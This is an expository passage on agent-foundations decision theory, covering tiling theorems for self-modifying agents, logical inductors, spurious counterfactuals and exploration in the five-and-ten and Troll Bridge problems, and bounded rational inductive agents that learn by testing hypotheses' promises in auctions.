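The agent's estimates for particular actions are different because U takes any sequence of actions as input, so the agent can recompute each past day with the other action. With the simulation unchanged, the other action would have earned 1. If the agent favours action 0, it learns that action 1 would have done better, and vice versa. It ends up giving each action a probability of about 1/2 and expecting a payoff of 1/2 from each.

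| Option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Take action 0 | 1/2 |
| Take action 1 | 1/2 |
| Take whatever action the agent chooses | 0 |

The starting assumption fails because the two descriptions of the agent's choice have different values, 0 and 1/2. The conclusion also fails, because even a program that always takes action 0 looks better than the agent's own choices.

The agent has good reason to want a replacement, because if the environment keeps simulating the old program after a rewrite, the new program can take the opposite action and receive 1 every day. This environment violates the fairness assumption, since the reward depends on how the agent decides, not just on what it does. A tiling theorem has to exclude such cases because an agent that understood its situation would rewrite itself.

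### Causal counterfactuals

The agent can evaluate actions it didn't take because U accepts any sequence of actions as input. Most work on logical inductors instead treats utility as an unknown number and estimates it conditional on the agent taking a certain action. These estimates are unstable for unlikely actions because the formula divides by the action's probability. If that probability is 0.0001, an error of 0.00005 in the numerator shifts the estimate by 0.5. A long sequence of unusual actions can be far less likely than that.

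Using U as a formula avoids the division, but it also makes the agent follow causal decision theory. To work out what would have happened under another action, the agent substitutes that action into the formula and holds fixed everything that doesn't causally depend on the action, including any prediction of what the agent would do.

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent an open box with $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent faces this choice repeatedly and reviews its past decisions, holding the contents of the boxes fixed. Taking both boxes would always have yielded $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so the agent learns to take both and then finds the closed box empty.

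The same method gives better results in other problems. In the 5-and-10 problem, some agents reason their way into taking five dollars when they could have ten, but this agent can put both choices into U and compare them. It also learns to refuse payment in XOR blackmail, where a predictor sends a demand for $1,000 under conditions that make paying look like good news even though it doesn't help. When the agent recomputes the case without the payment, it finds that it has $1,000 more.

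An agent using causal decision theory can tile in Eisenstat's setting because the setting excludes the main reason such an agent has to rewrite itself. In the contract example, the agent rewrote itself because its partners would respond to the change. In Eisenstat's setting, U depends only on actions, so nobody can respond to the agent's new program as such.

### Four conditions for expected-utility maximisers

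In August 2018 Diffractor tried to remove some of these restrictions in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. The agent can be any expected-utility maximiser with suitable beliefs, whether or not it uses a logical inductor. On each turn, its program returns an action x and a successor π, the program that will run next. The agent chooses the pair with the highest expected utility, conditional on its taking x.

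The proof requires four conditions:

- The agent expects the same utility from "whatever I do" as from the particular action it will take, conditional on taking that action.
- The environment is fair. Learning that the maximiser takes a certain action must not change the expected utility of another program taking the same action and continuing in its own way.
- The agent can copy its rivals. If it could have handed control to another program last turn, it must now be able to compute that program's action and consider the successor that the program would choose.
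- The agent trusts its later expectations even after supposing that some statement φ is true. In symbols, Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U) | φ) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ).

Conditioning solves the consistency problem in the punishing environment. If the agent supposes that it takes action 0, it concludes that the simulation also took action 0 and expects a payoff of 0. It reasons the same way about action 1, so it assigns the same value to "whatever I do" as to each particular action. But the environment still breaks the fairness condition, so the agent may have reason to change itself.

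Diffractor uses the example of a hamster dance to explain why an agent needs to be able to copy another program's moves. Suppose the environment rewards anyone who does the dance correctly. You half remember the steps, and another program knows them all. If you can't find out what the program would do next, you may do better by handing control to it, even though the environment is fair. But if you can compute its next move, you can make that move yourself and keep your own way of deciding.

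The proof assumes, for contradiction, that alongside some action x today, adopting a rival program looks strictly better than keeping the maximiser. Tomorrow, the maximiser could copy the rival's action and choice of successor. Since it will choose the best available pair of action and successor, it does at least as well as the rival by tomorrow's estimates. The conditions on consistency, fairness and copying extend this comparison from particular actions to the two programs. By conditional trust, today's estimates must then also rank the maximiser at least as high as the rival, which contradicts the assumption. If the conditions hold on every turn and the agent keeps its design when there is a tie, a maximiser will always choose maximisers.

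This improves on Eisenstat's theorem in two ways. The agent doesn't need to know now what the rival will do, as long as the agent's later self can find out in time to copy it. The proof also requires only one turn of lookahead, so it doesn't need a long chain of approximate comparisons between the agent's actions and B's.

### Objections to the conditions

A commenter on the post argued that the fairness condition was unnecessary because a utility that depends only on actions is already fair. Diffractor replied that the environment could contain a fixed predictor of what a maximiser would do. The payoff would still depend only on the actions, but learning that the maximiser takes an action would lower the expected payoff of that action. The commenter accepted this.

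Conditional trust is harder to defend. Diffractor conceded that it is false in general, but hoped it would hold when the later self is certain to know whether φ is true. The same commenter pointed out that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its axioms can't prove or disprove. Diffractor answered that the proof needs only statements about which action the agent took, and the next self will have observed that action. In a later comment, Diffractor was less confident that the condition holds for every φ.

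The previous section's conditional self-trust theorem gives partial support. If the market settles φ by day n, the price of φ that day will be near 0 or 1, and the theorem can use that price as a weight. But the resulting equality is only approximate and holds in the limit, and conditioning on φ again requires dividing by its probability. The proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* uses exact equalities, which logical inductors don't satisfy.

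The copying condition also limits which rivals the agent can consider. Diffractor has the agent search a finite list of programs that are sure to finish in reasonable time, and add to the list over time. The commenter worried that every program on such a list could be far from optimal. The theorem would then show only that the agent prefers its own design to poor alternatives.

Diffractor did not know how the agent would behave in the procrastination paradox or in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will later pay. Diffractor wanted a theorem that could handle cases like the latter, in which a future choice affects earlier events. The later results of Demski and colleagues concern updateless expected-utility maximisers.

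The proof also conflicts with exploration, which means occasionally taking actions that look inferior. An agent that explores doesn't always choose the best pair, so the claim that tomorrow's maximiser will do at least as well as its rival can fail. But an agent that never explores may give some actions a probability near zero, which makes its conditional estimates for those actions unreliable. For logical inductors, the useful guarantees about conditional estimates require the sum of an action's probabilities over all turns to be infinite. Taking the action with probability 1/n on turn n meets this requirement, but even that much exploration breaks the proof.

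## Actions never taken: spurious counterfactuals and exploration

Eisenstat's agent could put untaken actions into its utility formula, but most agents must rely on conditional estimates. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call a lasting error in such an estimate a spurious counterfactual. The agent avoids an action because it expects a bad result, so it doesn't get the evidence that would correct its estimate.

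### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant posed the problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor and faces the choice every day. Let A be the amount the agent takes, and let the utility U be A/10, so that taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. The agent follows this rule:

- If E(U | A = 5) > E(U | A = 10), take 5.
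- Otherwise, take 10.

E(U | A = 10) is the market's expectation of U given that the agent takes 10. It equals the price of a share that pays U dollars if A = 10 and nothing otherwise, divided by the price of the sentence "A = 10".

Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, such an agent settles on 5 and never learns to take 10, the better choice. His example uses a market much like the standard one, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. This trader spends it all on conditional bets, which pay out only if their condition comes true. The bets hold the estimate for taking 5 at about 0.5, which is correct, and the estimate for taking 10 near 0.

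Suppose the trader holds the estimate for 10 at 0.01. It sells one share that pays U if A = 10, and buys a hundredth of a share in "A = 10". At that estimate the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If the agent took 10, the trader would lose 99 cents. But the agent compares 0.5 for taking 5 with 0.01 for taking 10, so it takes 5. Both holdings are then worthless, and the trader loses nothing. By the next day the deductive process has released the agent's action and utility, so the trader can use its whole fortune to make the same bets again. (If the release takes longer, the trader can do this on a sparser series of days.) A poorer trader can bet that 10 is worth more, but its bets also pay nothing, so it never earns enough to move the price.

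The logical induction criterion permits this because it constrains prices but not the ratios between them. Suppose the market prices "A = 10" at 0.0001 and "A = 10 and U = 1" at 0.000001. The agent will take 5, so both sentences are false and both prices are nearly right. The price of "if A = 10, then U = 1" can be 0.999901, which is also nearly right. Yet the conditional probability of U = 1 given A = 10 is 0.01.

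This arithmetic also explains a fix that Eisenstat proposed in reply. The inductor would be propositionally consistent, meaning that its prices follow the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly, and it would give probability 1 to anything already proved. The sentence "if A = 10, then U = 1" has a short proof, so its price is 1 and the price of "A = 10 and U is not 1" is 0. If "A = 10" has any positive price, the conditional estimate must then be 1, and the agent takes 10.

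Eisenstat did not think this resolved the difficulty. The five-and-ten problem is only an illustration, motivated by cases where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action leads to and must generalise from experience. In those cases the probability of the conditional sentence is at best close to 1, so the ratio is again poorly constrained. He expected these cases to need new ideas.

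A reader suggested adding well-funded traders who bet that each action has at least some minimum probability, so that the market never rules out 10. This fails because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10 now and then, not if the market merely expects that it might. The same reader asked whether such a lopsided market represented the real difficulty. The answer was that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often analyse the worst case instead, and that they can expect problems found this way to have real counterparts in very capable agents. That expectation is a judgement, and Garrabrant's example proves only that the criterion by itself does not guarantee good choices.

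### Spurious proofs and spurious correlations

Agents that rely on proof can make the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", with x greater than y. It takes 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise. Let S be the sentence "if I take 5, I get $5, and if I take 10, I get $0".

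1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes 5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take 10, so the second half is trivially true as well.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's own axioms are enough to prove this, and by Löb's theorem they therefore prove S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking time does not help, because the argument works only if the search is long. An agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first informative one will take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But in a world that is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

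A real agent can't be certain of its own actions, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the conditional estimates well defined, but it doesn't make them sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. The best action looks bad to this agent because, if it supposes that it takes that action, it concludes that it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. The estimate is correct as a conditional probability, but it reflects what could have caused the action rather than what the action would cause, which is what the agent wanted to know.

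### Exploration

Exploration can supply the missing evidence. In epsilon exploration, each action keeps a probability of at least about ε, a small number such as 0.01. Garrabrant's exploring agent puts two checks ahead of its usual comparison:

- If P(A = 5) < ε, take 5.
- If P(A = 10) < ε, take 10.
- Otherwise, compare the two conditional expectations as before.

So the agent takes any action it is too sure it won't take. If the market prices "A = 10" clearly below ε, the agent takes 10 and the price turns out to be wrong. The price therefore settles near ε, and the agent takes 10 on roughly a fraction ε of days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict. On those days the rich trader loses 99 cents on each of its contracts, and it eventually runs out of money. Garrabrant's exploring agent converges to taking 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

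Exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent. If the agent could tell in advance that today was not an exploration day, it could treat exploration days as a separate case and ignore what it had learned on them.

However, more data does not always lead to more learning. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent. The variant predicts its own actions and the world's responses as a single sequence, so its actions count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. In their test environment, the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. They prove that some action sequences prevent the predictor from ever settling on this rule, even though every step confirms it. An adversary chooses these sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent's own policy would produce one. A normalised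 version of the predictor does learn every deterministic environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids the failure by building its predictor on reflective oracles, which bounded agents don't have.

Exploration also requires an agent to take actions it considers inferior. With ε at 0.01, it will do so about 100 times in 10,000 decisions. If it instead explores with probability 1/n on day n, the number falls to about ten, but the exploration never stops. A single exploratory action can ruin the agent if the action is bad enough.

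### An explored action is a different event

Garrabrant's more serious objection is that an agent can now take the same action either because it looked best or because the exploration rule required it, and the consequences may differ. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants a person who would not steal. Stealing once, at random, may benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may forgive a single lapse. But the interviewer won't hire the kind of person who steals. An applicant who learned about theft only from random lapses would therefore misjudge the consequences of being that kind of person.

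Garrabrant makes this exact by changing the utility to

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking 10, but it gets much more if the market predicts that it will take 5. If it reliably takes 5, the prediction is close to 1 and the utility is (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105. If it reliably takes 10, the prediction is close to 0 and the utility is 0.010. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent.

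With ε = 0.01, the exploring agent sees the following results.

| Usual action | P(A = 5) | Utility on days it takes 5 | Utility on days it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

In both rows, taking 10 yields 0.005 more. The market sets its price before anyone can tell whether the agent will explore, so an explored action never changes the prediction. The agent learns to take 10 and ends up with about 0.011.

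Each of its estimates is accurate. Given today's price, 10 really is the better choice. What the agent never samples is the effect of being an agent that reliably takes 5, and exploration can't show it this, because exploration consists of exceptions to what the agent reliably does. It would also gain from a rewrite. If it replaced its decision rule with the fixed instruction "take 5", it would earn about ten times as much once the market had learned of the change. So an agent can have accurate conditional estimates for every action and still fail to tile. (Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns agents that can't set aside what they have already computed.)

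The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The two may start out cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the agent's random defections, so each defection gets the agent a higher payoff than cooperating would, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects as well.

### LICDT and LIEDT

Since soon after logical induction appeared, researchers around MIRI have used two simple decision rules as baselines, both of which explore unpredictably. LIEDT, the evidential rule, values an action by the utility the inductor expects if the agent takes it. LICDT, the causal rule, uses the utility the inductor expects if the agent takes the action while exploring, on the theory that a random action is not correlated with anything else. If utility depends only on the action, in the same way every day,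 and no two actions are equally good, both rules converge to the best action except when exploring.

With predictors in the environment, each rule can do the opposite of what its name suggests. Philosophers usually expect evidential decision theory to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but LIEDT takes both when the utility is 10 times the market's probability that the agent takes one box, minus 1 if it does take one box. LIEDT already knows that probability, so its action tells it nothing more about the prediction, and it learns that taking one box always lowers utility by 1. If the predictor knows the action for certain, one box yields 9 and two boxes yield 0, so both rules take one box.

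Causal decision theory should refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. Suppose a disaster that would cause a loss of 2 has probability 0.01, and a blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent asks for 1. He sends his letter only if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay, but not both. When LICDT explores after receiving letters, it finds that paying always goes with no disaster and a loss of 1, and refusing with a disaster and a loss of 2. So it pays, although paying prevents nothing. This happens because the blackmailer can predict even LICDT's random actions, so they are not uncorrelated with the world as intended.

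An agent following either rule may also refuse to pay for a bad reason. If disasters are much rarer than exploration, a letter is strong evidence that the agent is about to pay. An agent that takes any action it is too sure it won't take must then refuse, because it was confident that it would pay.

### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat found a problem in which the exploration rule leads an agent to the wrong choice. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or wade through a stream and gain 0. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. *Troll Bridge* analyses a version in which the agent maximises expected utility but, to keep its estimates well defined, crosses whenever it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll counts that as a dumb reason. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and it reasons as follows.

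1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10. Then I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream.
2. If I cross anyway, it can't be because crossing looked best. It must be because I gave crossing probability zero.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent takes the stream. It would do the same if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing the bridge would cause the explosion. The bridge would have held if the agent had crossed because crossing looked best.

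According to *Troll Bridge*, which omits the proof for this case, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and still stop once it notices the Löbian argument. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and proves nothing, keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic about crossing.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since crossing really would be a sign that something had gone wrong. The reply was that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane, and that a player who starts by assuming only a madman would make it may reject it for that reason alone. Eisenstat's original post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, traces the fault to an inference that runs causally backwards, from the action to the proof search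 that must have produced it. The agent with the cosmic rays makes the same inference.

Unless a rule forces the agent to take actions it is sure it won't take, spurious proofs return, and these are much more common than troll bridges. Two proposals try to block the Löbian argument in other ways. *Passing Troll Bridge* limits how many shares a trader can move at once, so that a proof no longer guarantees that the agent will believe its conclusion. However, some efficient traders can then exploit the market with rapidly growing bets on settled sentences, which a true logical inductor would not allow. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) treats beliefs about untaken actions as subjective and constrained only by a few coherence conditions. The agent may then still expect crossing to go well after proving that it leads to disaster, so the proof need not stop it from crossing. The proposal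 does not settle which conditions would keep such beliefs sensible.

### Exploring a permanent rewrite

For tiling, the most important untaken action is rewriting one's own program. In a 2018 list of obstacles, Diffractor says that the problem of getting no feedback on untaken actions applies very strongly here. Exploration works for the two bills because the agent can take the wrong bill today, see the result, and choose again tomorrow by the same rule. After a permanent rewrite, the old rule never runs again, so only the successor can learn from the result, and it may not use what it learns as the original would have.

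The numbers are discouraging too. Suppose that from day 2 onwards the agent makes a permanent rewrite with probability 1/n on day n, using independent random numbers. The chance that the original program is still running after day n is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n.

If an agent explores by rewriting itself with probability 1/n on day n, starting on day 2, the probability falls to one in a thousand by day 1,000. The guarantees for conditional estimates require these probabilities to have an infinite sum, but if exploration is independent from day to day, an infinite sum also makes it certain that the agent will eventually rewrite itself. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the agent has an even chance of never rewriting itself, but the sum is finite and the guarantees no longer apply.

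Demski and colleagues make a related point in a remark on their main theorem for updateless agents, in which each self-modifying action can change the response to only one observation. They expect that future work can relax this restriction considerably, but they think some limit will remain in the most realistic theorems, especially for agents that learn. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at no finite time will it have observed all the consequences. This is true whether the change alters infinitely many responses directly or starts an endless chain of further changes. For example, an agent can't use the first million steps to distinguish a successor that behaves well only for that long from one that always behaves well.

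They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and it is weaker for agents that discount the future. In Eisenstat's setting, for instance, a long enough trial would determine the utility almost exactly, but the agent that ordered the trial would be gone by the time the result came in.

An agent could try a rewrite for a week and then have the old program restored. It could repeat this trial, but a temporary rewrite is a different event from a permanent one, just as committing a theft at random is different from being a thief. In the contract example, partners who know that the threat of punishment expires on Friday can break the contract on Saturday. An agent that learns by testing promises of reward has a similar difficulty, because it needs to be able to test a promise repeatedly.

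## Learning which actions to trust by testing promises

An agent can't learn what reward an action would have brought if it always avoids that action, but exploring at random makes it keep taking options it considers inferior. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard for choosing well that requires no beliefs about untaken actions. The agent consults many simple programs, each of which outputs a recommended action and its expected reward. The agent sometimes follows a recommendation and compares the actual reward with the stated one. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets their standard a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

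### A standard without counterfactual rewards

In some problems, no agent can reliably choose the option that would pay most, even though this seems a natural thing to require. In the simplified adversarial offer, the agent can take either 50 cents or a closed box. A predictor that can work out the agent's choice puts $1 in the box if the agent will take the cash, and leaves the box empty if the agent will take the box. Whichever the agent takes, the other would have paid 50 cents more.

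Researchers who study repeated choice usually measure regret, which is how much more another option would have paid, and require average regret to go to zero. In the adversarial offer, a deterministic agent has a regret of 50 cents every round. An agent could do better with a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require one.

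They also show that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 receives 0.25 and has no regret.

Their own theory therefore defines only the reward that the agent actually receives.

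### The two conditions

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options. It picks one, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives the reward rₜ. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The options can change between rounds, and the reward can depend on anything, including a prediction of the agent's choice. A hypothesis is a program that recommends one option each round and outputs a number pₜ between 0 and 1, called its promise.

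The first condition is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards on average:

lim sup (1/T) × [(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)] ≤ 0 as T → ∞.

An agent could satisfy this condition by always estimating 0 and choosing badly. The second condition, coverage, prevents that. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if pₜ > eₜ. A test set M for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The record of the hypothesis before round T is the sum of its surpluses and shortfalls on those tests:

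R_T = sum of (rₜ − pₜ) over all t in M with t < T.

The agent covers the hypothesis if one of the following is true:

- The hypothesis outpromises the agent in only finitely many rounds.
- For some test set, R_T goes to −∞ as T runs through the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent.

A BRIA must cover every hypothesis in some class, such as all programs that run within a given time limit. It can keep rejecting a hypothesis's high promises only if it keeps testing that hypothesis and the losses grow without limit.

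In the adversarial offer, one hypothesis always recommends the cash and promises 0.5. Its record is exactly 0 on any test set, so its promise can exceed a BRIA's estimate only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are at least 0.5, and by the first condition its average reward must also be at least 0.5. The box is empty whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the cash in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

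Comparing the average rewards of different policies could mislead the agent. Suppose it picks a number from a list each round and receives that number as its reward. Half the lists contain 0.2 and 0.4, and the other half contain 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always picks the larger number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy only on the low lists and the second only on the high lists, they average 0.4 and 0.6, and the worse policy looks better. Promises remove this bias because a hypothesis that recommends the larger number can promise 0.4 on low lists and 0.9 on high ones, and the rewards match those promises whichever lists the agent tests it on.

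### Building the agent with an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by keeping an account for each hypothesis, starting at zero, and holding an auction every round.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its current wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
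4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(t × i²) in round t.

The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

The adversarial offer illustrates the auction. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the box and promises 1, while hypothesis 2 recommends the cash and promises 0.5. Both bid 0 in round 1, and hypothesis 1 wins the tie. The box is empty, and hypothesis 1 then receives an allowance of 1 while hypothesis 2 receives 0.25. In round 2, hypothesis 1 wins with a bid of 1, loses all of it, and receives an allowance of 0.5.

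| Round | Bid for the box | Bid for the cash | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | box | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | box | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | box | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | cash | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | box | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | cash | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | cash | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 | box | 0 |

Because its allowance keeps shrinking, hypothesis 1 now takes longer and longer to accumulate enough to win again. Its next wins come in rounds 13, 22 and 36. It wins only 14 of the first 1,000 rounds, and the agent's average reward over all 1,000 rounds is 0.493.

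The auction satisfies the first condition because no account can go below zero. The total of the agent's estimates can therefore exceed its total rewards by no more than the allowances the hypotheses have received. With the allowances above, that is at most about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or an average of 0.012 per round, even with infinitely many hypotheses.

It also satisfies coverage. If a hypothesis kept outpromising the agent but stopped winning, its allowance would accumulate until its wealth reached 1. It could then bid its full promise, which is higher than the agent's estimate. This is impossible because the agent's estimate is the highest bid, so the hypothesis must win infinitely often. For the same reason, its wealth must be below its promise whenever it outpromises the agent. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost the rest of that money in tests, so its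 record goes to −∞.

The auction also avoids the failure in the five-and-ten problem, where a rich trader could hold down the market's estimate for the better action. In an auction, a low promise does not cancel a high one, no matter how wealthy the hypothesis making it is. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises its full value eventually wins, and the agent then receives the promised $10.

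To keep the computation finite, the agent can bring in hypotheses gradually. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can be any easily computed function that goes to infinity, however slowly. In general, the agent needs this extra factor. If a BRIA could run within the same limit as the hypotheses, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. That hypothesis would outpromise the agent whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, but the agent would never test it.

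### Guaranteed rewards and lotteries

The argument about the cash extends to any option with a guaranteed reward. Suppose that in each round some option gives a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and compute Lₜ. Then, in the limit, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes that extract money from an agent, since an agent that can choose a guaranteed amount will on average receive at least that much.

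A similar result holds for lotteries. If the options' rewards are independent random draws with efficiently computable means, then with probability 1 a BRIA does at least as well on average as the best lottery. The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the mean. By the law of large numbers, its record becomes positive if the agent keeps testing it, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

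A bounded agent should also treat some fixed but uncomputed facts as lotteries. Suppose an option in round t pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise, while the alternative pays 0.4 for certain. The agent can't compute the digit in time. If the digits are as patternless as they look, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 earns on average about 0.01 more than it promised each time it is tested. The agent must therefore come to estimate its reward at 0.49 or more. The same argument applies to any promise below 0.5, and the agent ends up taking the bet in nearly every round.

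The theorem requires the rewards to be unpredictable, meaning that the average difference between the rewards and their stated means must go to zero over any infinite set of rounds that a program of limited running time can select in advance. (The published definition omits the division by the number of rounds, but the proof depends on it.) This must hold even for programs as powerful as the agent, because the agent decides when to run tests. If it could foresee the digits, it might test the bet only when the digit was 0 and so reject a good hypothesis.

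A BRIA also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees its choices, because when it follows a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises a large reward, it gets that reward. In general, BRIAs choose what evidential decision theory recommends in such problems. Oesterheld had already drawn this connection for a simpler learning procedure in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (2018).

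This only partly answers Garrabrant's objection that an explored action is a different event from a habitual one. In his example, the agent gains most if the market predicts that it will take $5. A BRIA learns to take $5 if the market predicts each test. If the market's predictions are based only on the agent's habits, a rare test of taking $5 yields about 0.005, less than the 0.010 from taking $10 as usual. An agent that usually takes $10 can then satisfy both conditions and never discover that habitually taking $5 is better.

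### The folk theorem

The conditions also apply when the environment contains another BRIA. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two BRIAs that play the same game with each other every round. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee by fixing one action. In the limit, each BRIA receives at least this much on average. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs comes as close to that pattern as one likes.

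For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.75 and mutual defection pays each 0.25. A player who defects alone gets 1, and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation pays more than the maximin payoff of 0.25, so two BRIAs can settle on cooperating in nearly every round. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with two standard ways of learning to play games, fictitious play and regret minimisation, which necessarily end in defection.

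The proof constructs the two agents together, with shared random numbers, instead of using the auction. In this example, both could always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 90% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, one player takes an action to test hypotheses while the other responds with the action that hurts the first most. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.9 is therefore tested only when the other player defects too. Each test earns 0.25, which is 0.65 less than promised, so the agent is entitled to reject the hypothesis.

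Classical folk theorems explain cooperation by players' concern for future rounds, but a BRIA aims only at the current reward. Here, cooperation survives because the agents test defection under unfavourable conditions. The theorem shows that such agents exist, but not that two auction-based agents would learn to cooperate. It also covers patterns arbitrarily close to constant defection. The construction shows a problem for tiling, since an agent can satisfy coverage while testing a good option only when that option is sure to fail.

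### Testing a rewrite

The theory includes no theorem about self-modification, but it does let an agent learn from rival programs without replacing itself. If a rival runs quickly enough, a hypothesis can run it each round, recommend the action it picks and promise a reward. If the BRIA can rely on that reward whenever it follows the recommendation, it will earn at least that much on average. Diffractor's 2018 proof had to assume that the agent could copy its rivals in much the same way, and both arguments need a fairness assumption.

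Even so, a BRIA can have good reason to rewrite itself. In the version of XOR blackmail described earlier, a BRIA learns to pay, as LICDT does, if each letter counts as a round. But suppose the blackmailer demands 1, and there is a 1% risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of 2. Each time the blackmailer considers sending a letter, an agent that pays loses 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 on average, while an agent that refuses loses only 0.02. Before any letter arrives, the paying agent would therefore do better to rewrite itself to refuse.

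The theory evaluates one decision at a time, but the benefits of a rewrite usually come later. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, drawing on joint work with Eisenstat, says the auction solves the problem of untaken actions but explains in *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* why it is hard to extend to longer plans. Bidders could buy the right to carry out a whole sequence of actions and collect the eventual reward. But if nobody can force them to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can hold on to long plans cheaply and use the income to keep out better bidders.

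Forced sales create a different problem. Suppose a plan pays 15 if a coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, so it is worth 10 in advance. A sensible bidder pays 10 for it. If the coin lands heads, a second bidder, the "hyena", offers slightly more than 10 and takes over the contract. If it lands tails, the hyena makes no offer. The first bidder therefore receives about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, and will no longer pay 10. A worse plan, worth 8, can then win the auction. The first bidder could protect itself by making its bids depend on the coin, but it would then have to track many details that don't affect the plan's expected value. A separate prediction market could supply those details, but if it were tied too closely to the auction, the lack of feedback on untaken actions could return.

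Coverage also assumes that the agent can repeat its tests indefinitely, which a permanent rewrite rules out. The auction can still lead the agent to make one. Suppose a permanent rewrite is available every round and some hypothesis recommends it with a promise of 1. As long as the other bids stay below 1, that hypothesis will eventually save enough to win, as the box hypothesis did, and the agent will rewrite itself based on an untested promise. When *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* later used BRIAs in a tiling theorem, it therefore had them test ordinary actions assumed to be worth the same as the rewrite.

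## Why agents that update on computations want to change themselves

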